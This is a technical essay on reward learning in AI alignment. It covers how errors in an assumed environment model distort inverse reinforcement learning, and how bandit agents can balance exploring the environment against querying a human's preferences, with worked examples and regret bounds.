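Suppose a person can deliver a parcel herself, which is worth 1 to her, or give it to a courier, which is worth 0. The courier takes the north road 51 per cent of the time and the south road otherwise, and she doesn't care which. A robot watching her believes the courier takes each road half the time. She delivers the parcel herself.

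The robot considers a reward function that gives 0 for both roads, which is correct, and another that gives +M for the north road and −M for the south road. At odds of 50:50, the courier is worth 0 on average under either function, so both predict the same behaviour, including the same rate of mistakes if she is Boltzmann-rational. Watching her for longer doesn't help the robot tell them apart. At the true odds of 51:49, however, the second function makes the courier worth 0.51M − 0.49M = 0.02M. If M is 100, that is 2, which is more than she gets from delivering the parcel herself.

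As long as the robot also plans with odds of 50:50, it copies her and does no harm. But if it has already settled on the function with M = 100, learning the true odds makes its behaviour worse, because it then starts to use the courier and she loses 1 on every parcel.

This kind of change is called next-state redistribution. Let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the state, the action and the next state s′. Two reward functions differ by next-state redistribution with T if, for every state and action, they have the same expected reward when s′ is drawn from T. The rewards for individual next states can change as long as their average, weighted by T's probabilities, stays the same. A change that preserves this average under one T may not preserve it under another.

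### How far apart two reward functions are

To judge whether a learner got the reward function nearly right, we need a distance between reward functions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the STARC distance, which compares how two reward functions rank all policies in a given environment. Comparing the rewards number by number doesn't work, because multiplying every reward by 100 moves the function a long way without changing any decision, while a reward function with tiny values is close to its negative even though the two lead to opposite decisions.

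Three kinds of change leave that ranking intact: multiplication by a positive number, next-state redistribution, and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. In effect, the agent gets some reward early, on reaching a state, and loses it again on leaving. The STARC distance between two reward functions is half the ordinary distance between their standardized versions. To standardize a reward function, we take all the functions that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution, choose the one whose squared rewards have the smallest sum, and rescale it to length 1.

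A distance of 0 means two reward functions rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite order. A small distance guarantees that an agent optimising one function has little regret by the standard of the other, while a large distance means that some choice between policies leads to large regret. Under Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and orthogonal functions are about 0.71 apart, although Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as very large and as the distance between nearly orthogonal functions. Still, 0.5 is also the distance between any meaningful reward function and one that is indifferent between all policies, so a guarantee that allows errors of that size is of very little use.

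### The theorems on a misspecified T

Skalse and Abate prove two results about any behavioural model that next-state redistribution leaves unchanged, which includes all three standard ones. If T₁ and T₂ differ at all, nobody can guarantee that the inferred reward function has the right optimal policies (Theorem 62). Nor does a small error in T ensure a small error in the reward function. However close T₁ and T₂ are, nobody can guarantee that the STARC distance between the true and the inferred reward function is below 0.5 (Theorem 73). This holds whichever environment one uses to measure the distance, including the true one.

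The proof generalises the courier example. Let T₃ be the environment in which we measure the distance. Since T₁ and T₂ differ, at least one of them differs from T₃. Suppose T₂, on which the person acts, differs from T₃ at some state and action. Then there is a reward function R† that averages 0 under T₂ and 1 under T₃ for that state and action, and is 0 everywhere else. People with reward functions R† and −R† behave identically, because under T₂ both get an average reward of 0 for every state and action. But in T₃ the two functions rank policies in opposite order, so the distance between them is 1. Whatever reward function the learner infers is therefore at least 0.5 away from one of them.

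If T₁ is the one that differs from T₃, the same construction produces an R† that averages 0 under the learner's own T₁. The learner then can't distinguish R† from −R† even when the behaviour fits its model perfectly, which violates Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness.

Some errors in a behavioural model are harmless. A learner that has the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational person gets every reward wrong by the same factor, which doesn't change any decision. But the learner is as sensitive to errors in the discount factor γ as to errors in T, and Skalse and Abate prove the same kind of theorem for both. They find the result for γ more surprising, since researchers often choose γ more or less arbitrarily.

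### Why the simulation lemma still holds

The courier's value changes by 0.02M when the odds move from 50:50 to 51:49. This is the largest change that the argument behind the simulation lemma allows, which is half the L1 distance of 0.02 multiplied by the rewards' range of 2M. With M = 100, the value changes by 2, which is only 1 per cent of the range. But her choice between the courier and her own delivery depends on a difference of 1, or half a per cent of the range.

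The lemma limits the error relative to the largest reward, but the theorems concern how reward functions rank policies, and rankings can depend on differences much smaller than the largest reward. Planning starts from a fixed reward function, so the ratio of these differences to the largest reward is a known number. When the learner instead has to infer the reward function, it must choose among all the functions that fit, and the ratio can be arbitrarily small.

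### How far the result reaches

The theorems put no limit on M, but the example works only if M is large. At 51:49, the courier becomes the better choice only if M is above 50. If the true odds were 50.1:49.9, M would have to exceed 500. As the learner's T improves, the reward function must be more extreme to cause the same damage.

Scaling all rewards to lie between −1 and 1 doesn't remove these functions. With M = 100, the rewards for the two roads become +1 and −1, the reward for delivering the parcel herself becomes 0.01, and the robot makes the same mistake. Limiting M relative to the differences that decide between actions does help. If M can be at most 10 when her own delivery is worth 1, the error about the odds shifts the courier's value by at most 0.2, and the robot's choice is safe. Under such a limit, the damage again shrinks in proportion to the error in T.

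This suggests a test for a reward function that a learner has already inferred. For each state and action, the test multiplies the gap between the highest and lowest reward over the possible next states by ε/2, then compares the result with the difference in value between the best action and the next best. For M = 100, the result is 2, which exceeds the difference of 1, so the inferred function is fragile. For M = 10, the result is 0.2, so it is not. In a task with many steps, the simulation lemma serves the same purpose, with the range of the inferred rewards in place of Rmax.

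Passing the test shows that the robot's choices would survive a small correction to T, but not that the robot has the right reward function, because the true one may itself contain large rewards that nearly cancel. For example, a patient considering a risky operation may value success at +100 and failure at −100, and a change of one percentage point in the chance of success may decide whether to go ahead. Skalse and Abate warn that restricting the set of reward functions helps only if the true one is in the set and the learner never leaves it. Restricting the true function alone isn't enough, since every reward function has a distant counterpart that fits the same behaviour. A learner's preference for small or simple functions isn't enough either, because R† and −R† may be equally simple.

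Large errors in T can cause harm even when the rewards are ordinary. Skalse and Abate describe two versions of a grid. On the perfect grid, every move works as intended. On the slippery grid, a step to the right ends up to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these outcomes. Another might give −1 for a straight step to the right and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for the other directions, the two functions are indistinguishable on the slippery grid. On the perfect grid, the agent goes right under the first function and left under the second.

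A more common restriction is to let rewards depend only on the state and the action. Reward then can't be redistributed between next states, and Skalse and Abate accept that their two theorems may no longer apply. They also show that the problem can return through a combination of redistribution and potential shaping. In the courier example, suppose that on the following step every action on the north road has a reward of −100 and every action on the south road has a reward of 100. These rewards depend only on the state. They don't affect any choice on either road, and at 50:50 they cancel. At 51:49 and γ = 0.9, they lower the courier's value by 0.9 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.8. If other actions also lead to these roads, changing the immediate reward for each of those actions by a suitable amount can hide the effect.

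For Boltzmann-rational behaviour, Skalse and Abate add that on any restricted set, a wrong T is completely harmless only if it has the same effect as a wrong β. They conclude that the overall picture is "still mostly unchanged". Their argument does not fully support that conclusion, because the condition concerns learners that recover the ranking of policies exactly, and a learner that gets the ranking slightly wrong may still be useful. It remains an open question how large the error can be when rewards have a realistic form and size. Experiments by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, which Skalse and Abate also cite, give some reason for optimism. A wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors became smaller as the model improved.

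### Learning from an expert in a slightly different environment

The inferred reward function may also matter less than how well the learner performs with it. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study a learner that watches an expert in one environment and then has to act in another with a different transition function, T. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from an expert who drove a car with different technical characteristics. Rewards depend only on the state. The learner knows its own T but not the expert's, and it sees only the share of time, discounted by γ, that the expert spends in each state. It then looks for the most random policy that matches those shares in its own environment.

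Viano and colleagues compare this learner with one whose expert demonstrated in the learner's own environment. The difference in value is at most γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² times the L1 distance between the two transition functions, where |R|max is the largest reward in absolute size. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 0.9, and values can range from −10 to 10. If a learner studies an expert's behaviour in a simulator, the bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 when the distance is no more than about 0.001.

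This loss grows only in proportion to the error, which is consistent with Theorem 73 because the bound concerns the true reward the learner collects in its own environment. A learner can perform almost as well as it should there and still hold a reward function that would mislead it elsewhere. The bound also assumes that some policy in the learner's environment can reproduce the expert's use of time, and Viano and colleagues derive a condition for when one exists.

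In their smallest example, the first of two actions leads from the starting state to a good state, worth 1 per step for ever, and the second leads to a bad state, worth −1 per step for ever. The expert always chooses the good action, but in its environment that action fails 5 per cent of the time and leads to the bad state. In the learner's environment the good action never fails, so the learner can match the expert's outcomes only by deliberately choosing the bad action 5 per cent of the time. It mistakes the expert's bad luck for a preference, which reduces its value from 9 to 8.1 when γ = 0.9.

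Viano and colleagues correct this by training the learner against an imaginary opponent. At each step, the opponent takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move, and the learner must still match the expert. If that probability is 5 per cent in the example, the opponent's moves account for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner always chooses the good action and the loss disappears. The robust method does not guarantee this in general, and the upper bound they prove for it is worse than the one for the standard method.

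Viano and colleagues tested both methods on four gridworlds and on a grid with coloured objects, where the reward depends on the distance to certain objects and a neural network has to learn it. The learner and the expert could move one cell in any of four directions, but with some probability a move sent them to a random cell. This probability was 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent for the expert and 0, 5 or 10 per cent for the learner, giving 15 combinations on each grid. On a grid of 100 cells, the largest mismatch is an L1 distance of about 0.4. They measured how much true reward each learner collected in its own environment and compared it with the reward collected by an agent that knew the true reward function.

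As the expert's environment became noisier, the standard learner did steadily worse, in line with the theory. The robust learner's performance stayed close to that of the agent that knew the reward function, though it was sometimes slightly worse than the standard learner's when the expert's environment had little noise. A version of the robust learner for continuous spaces also did better than its standard counterpart, on average over five runs.

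The main comparison somewhat overstates how well the robust method would do in use, because Viano and colleagues tried opponents of four strengths, from 5 to 20 per cent, and reported the best result. A learner in use has to choose the strength in advance. If the opponent is too weak, the steady decline returns, and if it is too strong, the learner becomes overcautious. They recommend half the estimated L1 distance between the two environments, so the learner needs at least a rough idea of how wrong its T is for the expert. The tests also used only one simple kind of mismatch, evenly spread random noise, whereas a heavier car differs from a lighter one more systematically.

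### Demonstrators with false beliefs

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimate three things from a person's demonstrations: her reward function, the true T, and the T she believes in, which may differ from both the true T and the learner's. Their method looks for the combination that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. The probability of each recorded step is the probability that she would choose the action, given her rewards and beliefs, times the probability that the action leads to the observed next state, given the true T. The method starts with a rough estimate of T from the recorded transitions, then gradually improves all the estimates together.

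A learner that observes people's behavior can learn about parts of the environment that nobody visits. If a person walks around a forest when the route through it is shorter, that is evidence that walking through the forest is slow or unreliable, even though the data contain no steps inside it.

Herman and colleagues tested the idea on a map made from a satellite image. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went to the left or right of the intended direction. In the forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3. The simulated traveller received a reward for bright ground, such as roads, and another for the goal. The method estimated the weights of these two rewards and 45 transition parameters together. It recovered the transitions and the traveller's policy more accurately than two standard methods, and it needed far fewer demonstrations for a good estimate. It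 also did better when the researchers transferred what it had learned to a second map.

However, the simulated traveller knew the true T, and the method assumed that she did. The experiment therefore tests the joint estimation of rewards and environment, but not the case of a demonstrator with false beliefs. That case is harder because, when her beliefs may be false, observed transitions are no longer evidence of what she believes, and both her beliefs and her preferences have to be inferred from her actions.

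Suppose she gives the parcel to the courier. She may value this at 2 whichever road the courier takes. Or she may value the north road at +10 and the south road at −10, and believe that the courier goes north 60 per cent of the time, which also gives an expected value of 2. Recording the courier's routes would show how often the courier goes north, but not how often she believes this happens. Skalse and Abate cite a related impossibility result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. If a learner has to infer both the reward function and the behavioural model from one stream of data, and prefers the simplest combination, it always has degenerate solutions.

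More varied evidence can help. Skalse and Abate recommend combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of data, and asking her directly which road she prefers would settle whether M is 0. They also cite Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch, who showed that observing a person in several environments narrows down the reward function. In the original example, suppose the courier's odds change to 60:40, and she knows this but still delivers the parcel herself. The courier is then worth 0.2M, which can't be more than 1, so M is at most 5. If she also delivers it herself at 40:60, M is at least −5. Within these limits, confusing 51:49 with 50:50 changes the courier's value by at most 0.1, and the error no longer affects what the robot should do.

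## How to learn the environment and the human's preferences together

A robot that knows neither the courier's odds nor the customer's wishes can watch the courier, question the customer, or do some of each. Learning takes steps it could have used to deliver parcels. The simplest model of this choice is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, called arms, without knowing how good each one is. A bandit has no states, so the agent's actions don't change what it can do later, and there are no traps. The only remaining problem is how to divide effort between the two kinds of learning.

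### The bandit alignment problem

Jeon and Van Roy define a bandit alignment problem with two sets of actions. Environment actions produce outcomes with probabilities that depend on an unknown parameter φ. Queries to the human produce answers with probabilities that depend on an unknown parameter θ, which represents the human's preferences. The agent never sees the reward, which depends on the action, the outcome and θ.

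They analyse one instance in detail. Picture a robot that orders lunch for someone from N dishes. Each dish arrives spicy with probability φ and mild otherwise, and θ measures how much she likes that dish spicy, on a scale from 0 to 1. A spicy dish gives a reward of θ and a mild one gives 1 − θ, so the expected reward from ordering is

φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ).

If φ is 0.9, this is 0.74 when θ is 0.8 and 0.26 when θ is 0.2. Instead of ordering, the robot can use a step to ask how she likes a particular dish. She answers "spicy" with probability θ, and the step has a reward of −1. The robot sees what arrives and hears her answers, but it can't tell how much she enjoyed the meal. Every dish has its own φ and θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over each.

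Regret here is the total reward lost compared with always ordering the dish that is best given the true φ and θ, averaged over the prior. Jeon and Van Roy claim only that the reward function produces the right trade-offs, not that it is realistic. Usefully, the human doesn't have to know φ. She says how she likes her food, and the robot works out which dish is likely to arrive that way, whereas the human in the off-switch game has to judge a whole plan. The model is less realistic in treating each answer as an independent draw. This lets the robot estimate θ precisely by asking the same question a hundred times, when a real person would probably just repeat the same answer.

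The problem is a simplified version of the hidden-utility bandit, which *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) proposed as a model of learning from several people. In the original, each arm produces an item with unknown probabilities. The agent sees the item but not the utility it receives from it. It can pay one of several teachers, who differ in price and reliability, to compare two items. The teachers are Boltzmann-rational, so one with parameter β prefers item i to item j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(Uᵢ − Uⱼ))), where U is utility.

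Their main example is a program that recommends conferences to a student. At one conference, 80 per cent of the papers are applied and 20 per cent are theoretical. At another, 20 per cent are applied and 80 per cent are about benchmarks. If applied papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, the first conference is worth 6.6 per paper and the second 5.6. If applied papers are worth only 6, the first is worth 5.0 and the second 5.2. The student ranks the three types of paper the same way in both cases, so the program needs to know how much more the student values applied papers, as well as the mix of papers at each conference.

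Freedman and colleagues point out that an unreliable teacher can be more informative here than a reliable one. A professor with β = 50 picks the applied paper every time, whether applied papers are worth 8 or 6. One with β = 0.5 would pick it 82 per cent of the time if they are worth 8 and 62 per cent if they are worth 6, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference in value. But the noisy professor in their example has β = 0.01, which makes the two frequencies 50.75 and 50.25 per cent. The program would need about 10,000 comparisons for the gap between those frequencies to equal one standard error.

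In the earlier hidden-utility bandit, the agent starts without knowing either the arms' probabilities or the utilities. Jeon and Van Roy nevertheless say that earlier work had not addressed the challenge of exploring the environment and human preferences simultaneously. They add a problem simple enough for proving theorems about regret.

### What each kind of information is worth without the other

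The expected reward from a dish can also be written as

1/2 + 2(φ − 1/2)(θ − 1/2).

The agent's beliefs about φ and θ stay independent, because deliveries are evidence only about φ and answers only about θ. So the same formula gives the expected reward under uncertainty, with the agent's mean estimates in place of φ and θ. If either mean is 1/2, the product is zero and the dish's expected reward is 1/2. A robot that perfectly knows either her tastes or how the dishes arrive, but has no idea about the other, therefore can't do better than a robot that knows nothing.

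Suppose there are two dishes and the robot knows that φ is 0.9 for both. It asks about the first. With a uniform prior, one answer of "spicy" raises the mean of θ from 1/2 to 2/3, and one answer of "mild" lowers it to 1/3. After "spicy", the first dish is worth 0.633 and the robot orders it. After "mild", the first dish is worth 0.367 and the robot orders the other, which is still worth 0.5. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 0.567, a gain of about 0.067 on every later step. The robot got −1 for asking instead of the 0.5 it would have had from ordering, and it takes about 23 later steps to make up that loss of 1.5.

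The gain from a first question is in general |φ − 1/2|/6 per step, with the robot's mean estimate in place of φ, if the robot learns nothing more afterwards:

| What the robot knows about the dish | Mean of φ | Gain per step | Steps to repay the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | never |
| It arrived spicy once | 0.67 | 0.028 | 54 |
| It arrives spicy nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.067 | 23 |
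| It always arrives spicy | 1 | 0.083 | 18 |

A question in the first row can still be useful, since the robot may find out about φ later and then use the answer. But in this problem the robot should order first. Until the human has answered a question, every dish has an expected reward of exactly 1/2, so the robot loses no expected reward by trying them all.

Knowing the environment also helps the robot choose which questions to ask. A dish that arrives spicy half the time is worth 1/2 to everyone, so the robot has no reason to ask about it. Among 16 dishes, the φ farthest from 1/2 is on average 0.47 away, and it takes about 19 steps for the benefit of asking about that dish to make up for the reward lost by asking. For a dish chosen at random, φ is on average 0.25 away from 1/2, and it takes about 36 steps. An agent that had to choose all its questions before it knew anything about the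 environment would ask many that didn't matter.

### Exploring for a fixed time

Developers of language models usually collect human judgements in a separate phase, train the model on them and then release it. Jeon and Van Roy model this practice as an "explore then exploit" agent. For the first τ steps, the agent takes the most informative action, which in this problem is the dish or question it has tried least often. After that, it always orders the dish with the highest expected reward and never asks another question, because a question always has a reward of −1.

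They prove that this agent's regret grows at least in proportion to the sum of the number of actions and T, the number of steps. However long τ is, the agent may have misjudged which dish is best, and it may then lose a little on every step for ever. Freedman and colleagues use a similar two-phase agent as their baseline and describe it as the dominant approach in practice.

The theorem keeps τ fixed while T grows without limit. A designer who knows roughly how long the agent will be in use can choose τ accordingly, and then the conclusion changes. Suppose the agent tries every action m times:

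1. Exploration costs an amount proportional to N × m.
2. The estimates of φ and θ are then typically wrong by about 1/√m. An error in either changes a dish's expected reward by no more than the error itself, so the chosen dish falls short of the best by at most a small multiple of 1/√m.
3. The total regret is therefore at most of the order of Nm + T/√m, ignoring logarithms.
4. This is smallest when m is about (T/N)^(2/3), and the regret is then of the order of N^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

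So the average loss per step shrinks to zero as T grows. With 16 dishes and a million steps, standard bounds on estimation errors suggest trying each action about 1,400 times, or 46,000 steps of exploration. They guarantee a total regret below about 210,000, whatever the true φ and θ are. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves the same T^(2/3) rate for a two-phase agent in an ordinary bandit, where the agent sees its rewards.

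An agent that doesn't know T can spread its exploration out instead. Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret grows linearly if the agent keeps asking questions at a fixed rate, or if it never lets the probability of any action fall below a fixed level. They conclude that epsilon-greedy, which picks a random action with a small probability at each step, also fails. But in the textbook's version, that probability falls over time so that the number of exploratory steps up to step t grows like t^(2/3), and the fixed-rate result doesn't apply.

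A linear loss can also be small. A robot that keeps asking one question every thousand steps loses at most 0.002 per step, on average, by asking. Continuing to ask at a fixed rate is sensible if tastes or kitchens change, as they do outside the model. But in Jeon and Van Roy's problem, φ and θ never change, so any question the robot asks after finding the best dish only adds to its loss.

### Average regret is lower still

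The T^(2/3) calculation is for the worst possible φ and θ. Jeon and Van Roy instead average regret over uniform priors. A two-phase agent does better on that measure, because dishes that are hard to tell apart usually have nearly equal values. After m tries of each action, the agent chooses wrongly only if two dishes differ in value by less than about 1/√m. The chance of that is about 1/√m, and the loss per step is then at most about 1/√m, so the average loss per step is on the order of 1/m rather than 1/√m. For a given number of dishes, average total regret is on the order of m + T/m. This is smallest when m is about √T, and average regret then grows only as √T.

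Medical statisticians have studied the same balance. In *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) consider a population of N patients, some of whom take part in a trial of two treatments, while the rest later get the treatment that looks better. If the prior is smooth, the best trial size grows as √N. They studied the question because standard sample sizes are set without considering how many people the result will benefit, and a standard trial for a rare disease may need more patients than exist.

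Their formula applies to the robot with two dishes and a known φ of 0.9 if we treat each question as a trial patient with a gain of −1 and each later meal as a patient treated after the trial. It gives about 0.2 × √T questions per dish, so over 10,000 steps the robot should ask about 20 questions on each dish and then stop. Its total regret averages about 130, half from the questions and half from later mistakes. The case against exploring first therefore applies only to choosing the length of exploration without considering how long the agent will be used.

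### Why Thompson sampling never asks

Thompson sampling is a popular method for ordinary bandits. At each step, the agent draws one guess about all the unknown quantities from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that guess were true. It tries uncertain arms fairly often, because some guesses make them look best, and it gradually stops trying arms that the evidence suggests are worse.

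In the bandit alignment problem, this agent never asks a question. A question has a reward of −1 and every dish has an expected reward of at least 0, so asking is not the best action under any guess. Jeon and Van Roy point out that the same problem affects upper-confidence-bound methods, which choose the action with the highest plausible reward. These methods take an action only if it might be optimal, so they never ask a question, which is useful only for improving later actions.

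Jeon and Van Roy also state, in their Lemma 4, that the Thompson agent chooses among the dishes uniformly at random. This is true for two dishes but generally false for three or more. The agent learns φ from deliveries but nothing about θ. Suppose it has learned that φ is 0.9 for one dish and 0.6 for the other two. Since θ could be anything between 0 and 1, the first dish could be worth anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the others anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The first dish is best with probability 0.46 and each of the others with probability 0.27, so the agent orders them in those proportions. With two dishes, both values are spread symmetrically around 1/2, so each dish is the better one half the time.

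The error doesn't affect the next theorem, that the agent's regret is linear. As long as the mean of every θ is 1/2, every dish has an expected reward of 1/2, so the proportions in which the agent orders them make no difference. With 16 dishes, the best one gives a reward of about 0.80 on average, so the agent loses about 0.30 on every step forever, even if it learns the kitchen perfectly.

The same difficulty arises in problems with states. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) includes a test where the agent sees its rewards only after a series of costly actions in the right order. The optimal policy never takes those actions, because an agent that already knew the rewards wouldn't need to see them. An agent that imitated the optimal policy from the start would never learn the rewards.

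### Information-directed sampling

Information-directed sampling gives the agent a reason to ask. At each step, it chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to minimise the information ratio:

(expected regret on this step)² / (information gained on this step).

Information here means the expected reduction in the joint entropy of the agent's beliefs about φ and θ. An action can have a low ratio because the agent gives up little reward by taking it or because the agent learns a lot from it. The agent never has to randomize among more than two actions.

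With 16 dishes and no evidence, a delivery and an answer are equally informative, at about 0.19 nats each (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). An order has an expected regret of about 0.30 and a question about 1.80, so the agent starts by ordering and learns about the environment at no extra regret. It learns less from each further delivery of the same dish. According to the ratio, questions become worthwhile once a delivery carries about one eleventh as much information as a first answer, which happens after roughly 26 orders of each dish.

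But this version of the method ignores the joint value of the two kinds of information. It counts all information about φ and θ equally, including information that can't affect any decision. When choosing its first question, the agent is indifferent between asking about a dish that always arrives spicy and asking about one that arrives spicy half the time, although the second answer would be useless. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making*, discuss the same weakness in a related version of the method and address it by counting only information that helps to distinguish between the actions that might still be best.

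Jeon and Van Roy prove that the regret of information-directed sampling is at most

√(33 ln(4T)) × |A|^(3/4) × T^(3/4),

where |A| is the number of actions, dishes and questions together. The proof has four steps:

1. For any agent, regret is at most the square root of the sum of its information ratios, multiplied by the square root of all the information it gains.
2. The total information is at most |A| ln(4T), so it grows very slowly.
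3. Information-directed sampling has the lowest possible ratio at every step, so any other agent's ratio is an upper limit on it. They use a modified Thompson agent, which picks a dish by Thompson sampling and then, with a small probability ε, asks about the dish instead of ordering it.
4. They set ε to √(|A|/T), and the bound follows.

The last step gives a weaker bound in T than it could. The intermediate result, Theorem 20, holds for any ε, and setting ε to (|A|/T)^(1/3) instead gives √(33 ln(4T)) × |A|^(5/6) × T^(2/3). This is slightly worse in the number of actions but better in T, and it matches the rate of the two-phase agent.

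No agent can lose more than 2 per step, so a bound is useful only once it falls below 2T. With 16 dishes, the published bound takes about a billion steps to fall below 2T, while the improved bound takes about ten million.

The proof also shows how to repair Thompson sampling. The proof's first step holds for every agent, and the limit on the ratio comes from the modified Thompson agent, so the modified agent has the same guarantee as information-directed sampling. With 16 dishes and a million steps, it would replace about 3 per cent of its orders with questions.

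### The lowest regret an agent can achieve

No agent can guarantee a better rate than T^(2/3) for every φ and θ, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kirschner and colleagues study bandits in which what the agent observes can differ from the reward of its action. In one of their examples, called apple tasting, a seller can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, and then can't sell it. They prove that such problems with finitely many actions fall into four classes. In trivial problems, one action is always best. The lowest worst-case regret grows as √T in easy problems and as T^(2/3) in hard ones. In hopeless problems it grows linearly, because no action gives the agent the information it needs.

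By their definitions, ordering lunch is a hard problem even if the robot knows φ for every dish. Suppose two dishes differ in value by 0.01 and the robot has T = 1,000,000 steps. It needs roughly 10,000 questions to find out which dish is better, and each question reduces its total value by more than 1. If it doesn't find out, it may lose 0.01 on every step, which also adds up to 10,000, or T^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit, the robot would learn about the dishes by ordering them, and would lose only 0.01 each time it ordered the worse one. A robot that must also learn φ can't have a better guarantee than one that knows it.

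Kirschner and colleagues prove that their version of information-directed sampling achieves the best possible rate in all four classes, up to logarithmic factors. This supports Jeon and Van Roy's choice of method, but the theorem covers only rewards that are linear in the unknown parameters. Here the expected reward contains the product of φ and θ, so it is linear in the unknowns only if φ or θ is known.

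Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the true rate for information-directed sampling is √(|A|T), as in ordinary bandits. This rate can't be guaranteed for every φ and θ, but it may well hold for the average over uniform priors, which is what they measure. The average case is plausible because a suitably timed two-phase agent already achieves √T on average.

### What the experiments add

Jeon and Van Roy compared three agents on ten random problems with 16 dishes each. One used information-directed sampling. The other two first explored by trying each of the 32 actions 100 times (3,200 steps) or 500 times (16,000 steps), and then exploited. The regret of these two-phase agents rose steeply during exploration, flattened, and later grew linearly again, because in some problems they had settled on the wrong dish. The regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly as √T, much more slowly than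 the published bound allows.

The experiment is good evidence that the method works on this problem and that the T^(3/4) bound is loose. It is weaker evidence against exploring first. Half of all exploratory steps are questions, so the average loss per exploratory step is about 1.05, which totals 3,400 and 17,000 for the two exploration lengths. Neither agent chose its exploration length to suit the horizon or used what it had learned about the dishes to decide what to ask, although much of the saving comes from the latter. The number of problems in which an agent picks the wrong dish also overstates the harm if that dish is nearly as good as the right one.

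Freedman and colleagues provide a better test of when to ask. Their method, active teacher selection, treats the unknown probabilities and utilities as the hidden state of a POMDP and plans ahead with a tree search, so it can account for the later benefits of asking a question. They ran it 25 times on each of 20 versions of the conference problem, for 1,000 steps per run. The comparison agents explored for 50, 100 or 200 steps. The two that explored longest found the best conference about as often as active teacher selection did, but they earned less reward because they explored more. Active teacher selection asked less often at the start and kept asking occasionally throughout the run. It also ended with the most accurate estimates of the utilities.

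In a second application, the arms are vaccines, the items are patients' symptoms and the teachers are COVID-19 tests with different prices and error rates. An agent that vaccinated at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more reward on average than one using active teacher selection, but it learned nothing about which vaccine was best. An agent that maximises reward over a short period can be right not to consult teachers, so people who want to know afterwards which arm is best have to include that in the objective.

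Jeon and Van Roy object that POMDP solvers don't scale to large problems, and they point out that information-directed sampling has approximate versions that work with neural networks. The objection is fair, but their experiment has only 16 arms, so it doesn't show that their method scales either.

### Later work on learning both at once

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor, and its setting has states as well as unknown preferences. The agent starts with a prior over both the transition function T and the reward function. In each episode, it runs two policies from the same starting state for H steps, and a human indicates which run she prefers. The agent chooses policies by adding a bonus for information to the expected reward, instead of dividing one by the other. Qi and colleagues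 prove that the expected total regret over K episodes is at most of the order of H² × √(SAK), ignoring logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, and ignoring constants too, this is 2,000 × √K. An agent can lose at most 10 per episode, so the bound becomes informative only after about 40,000 episodes.

They reach √K because their agent gives up nothing to get an answer. Every episode includes a comparison of two runs that the agent was going to make anyway. Kirschner and colleagues find the same contrast in bandit problems. If the agent can compare any two actions by trying both, the problem is easy, because it loses almost no reward by comparing two nearly equal actions. We therefore can't use the √K result to predict how well an agent would do if its questions took up someone's time. Each episode also starts afresh,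 so the agent can always recover from a mistake. Oddly, the method's information bonus counts the hidden rewards of each run as well as what the agent observes, so it can be larger than what the agent learns.

In other models, the human may be unable to answer. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that sees its reward only through a monitor, such as a supervisor who sometimes leaves the room. When the supervisor leaves, the task stays the same but the agent gets no feedback. The monitor's state can depend on what the agent does in the environment, so the agent may have to learn how to keep the supervisor present. The agent may never be able to observe the reward for some outcomes. After enough attempts, it assumes the worst about these outcomes and avoids them. In the lunch problem, a robot following this rule would never order a dish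 it can't ask about.

Builders of household robots have combined the two kinds of learning in a single policy. In *ADAPT* (2025), the agent knows its goal, such as preparing a meal, but not the user's preferences, such as dairy-free milk. At each step it can handle an object, explore, ask the user a question or stop. The reward is 1 or 0 for the whole task, depending on how well the agent's actions fit the user's preferences, with no separate penalty for asking questions. An agent trained on that reward alone has little reason to look in the fridge before asking which milk to use.

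Few researchers seem to be working on the joint problem. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers and identifies three lines of bandit research on alignment. The first studies how to choose which comparisons to show human annotators, the second how to keep updating a model from new comparisons, and the third how to choose pieces of text from which to build training examples. All three are about obtaining or using preference data efficiently, and none has the agent learn an unknown environment at the same time.

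The human may also be learning how the environment works. This doesn't matter in the lunch problem, because she answers questions about her tastes, but it does if the robot learns from what she orders, since her early orders also reflect what she doesn't yet know about the kitchen. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a predictor that watches such a learner and tries to infer her reward function. They consider learners whose average regret shrinks to zero and learners who gradually approach Boltzmann-rational behaviour. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

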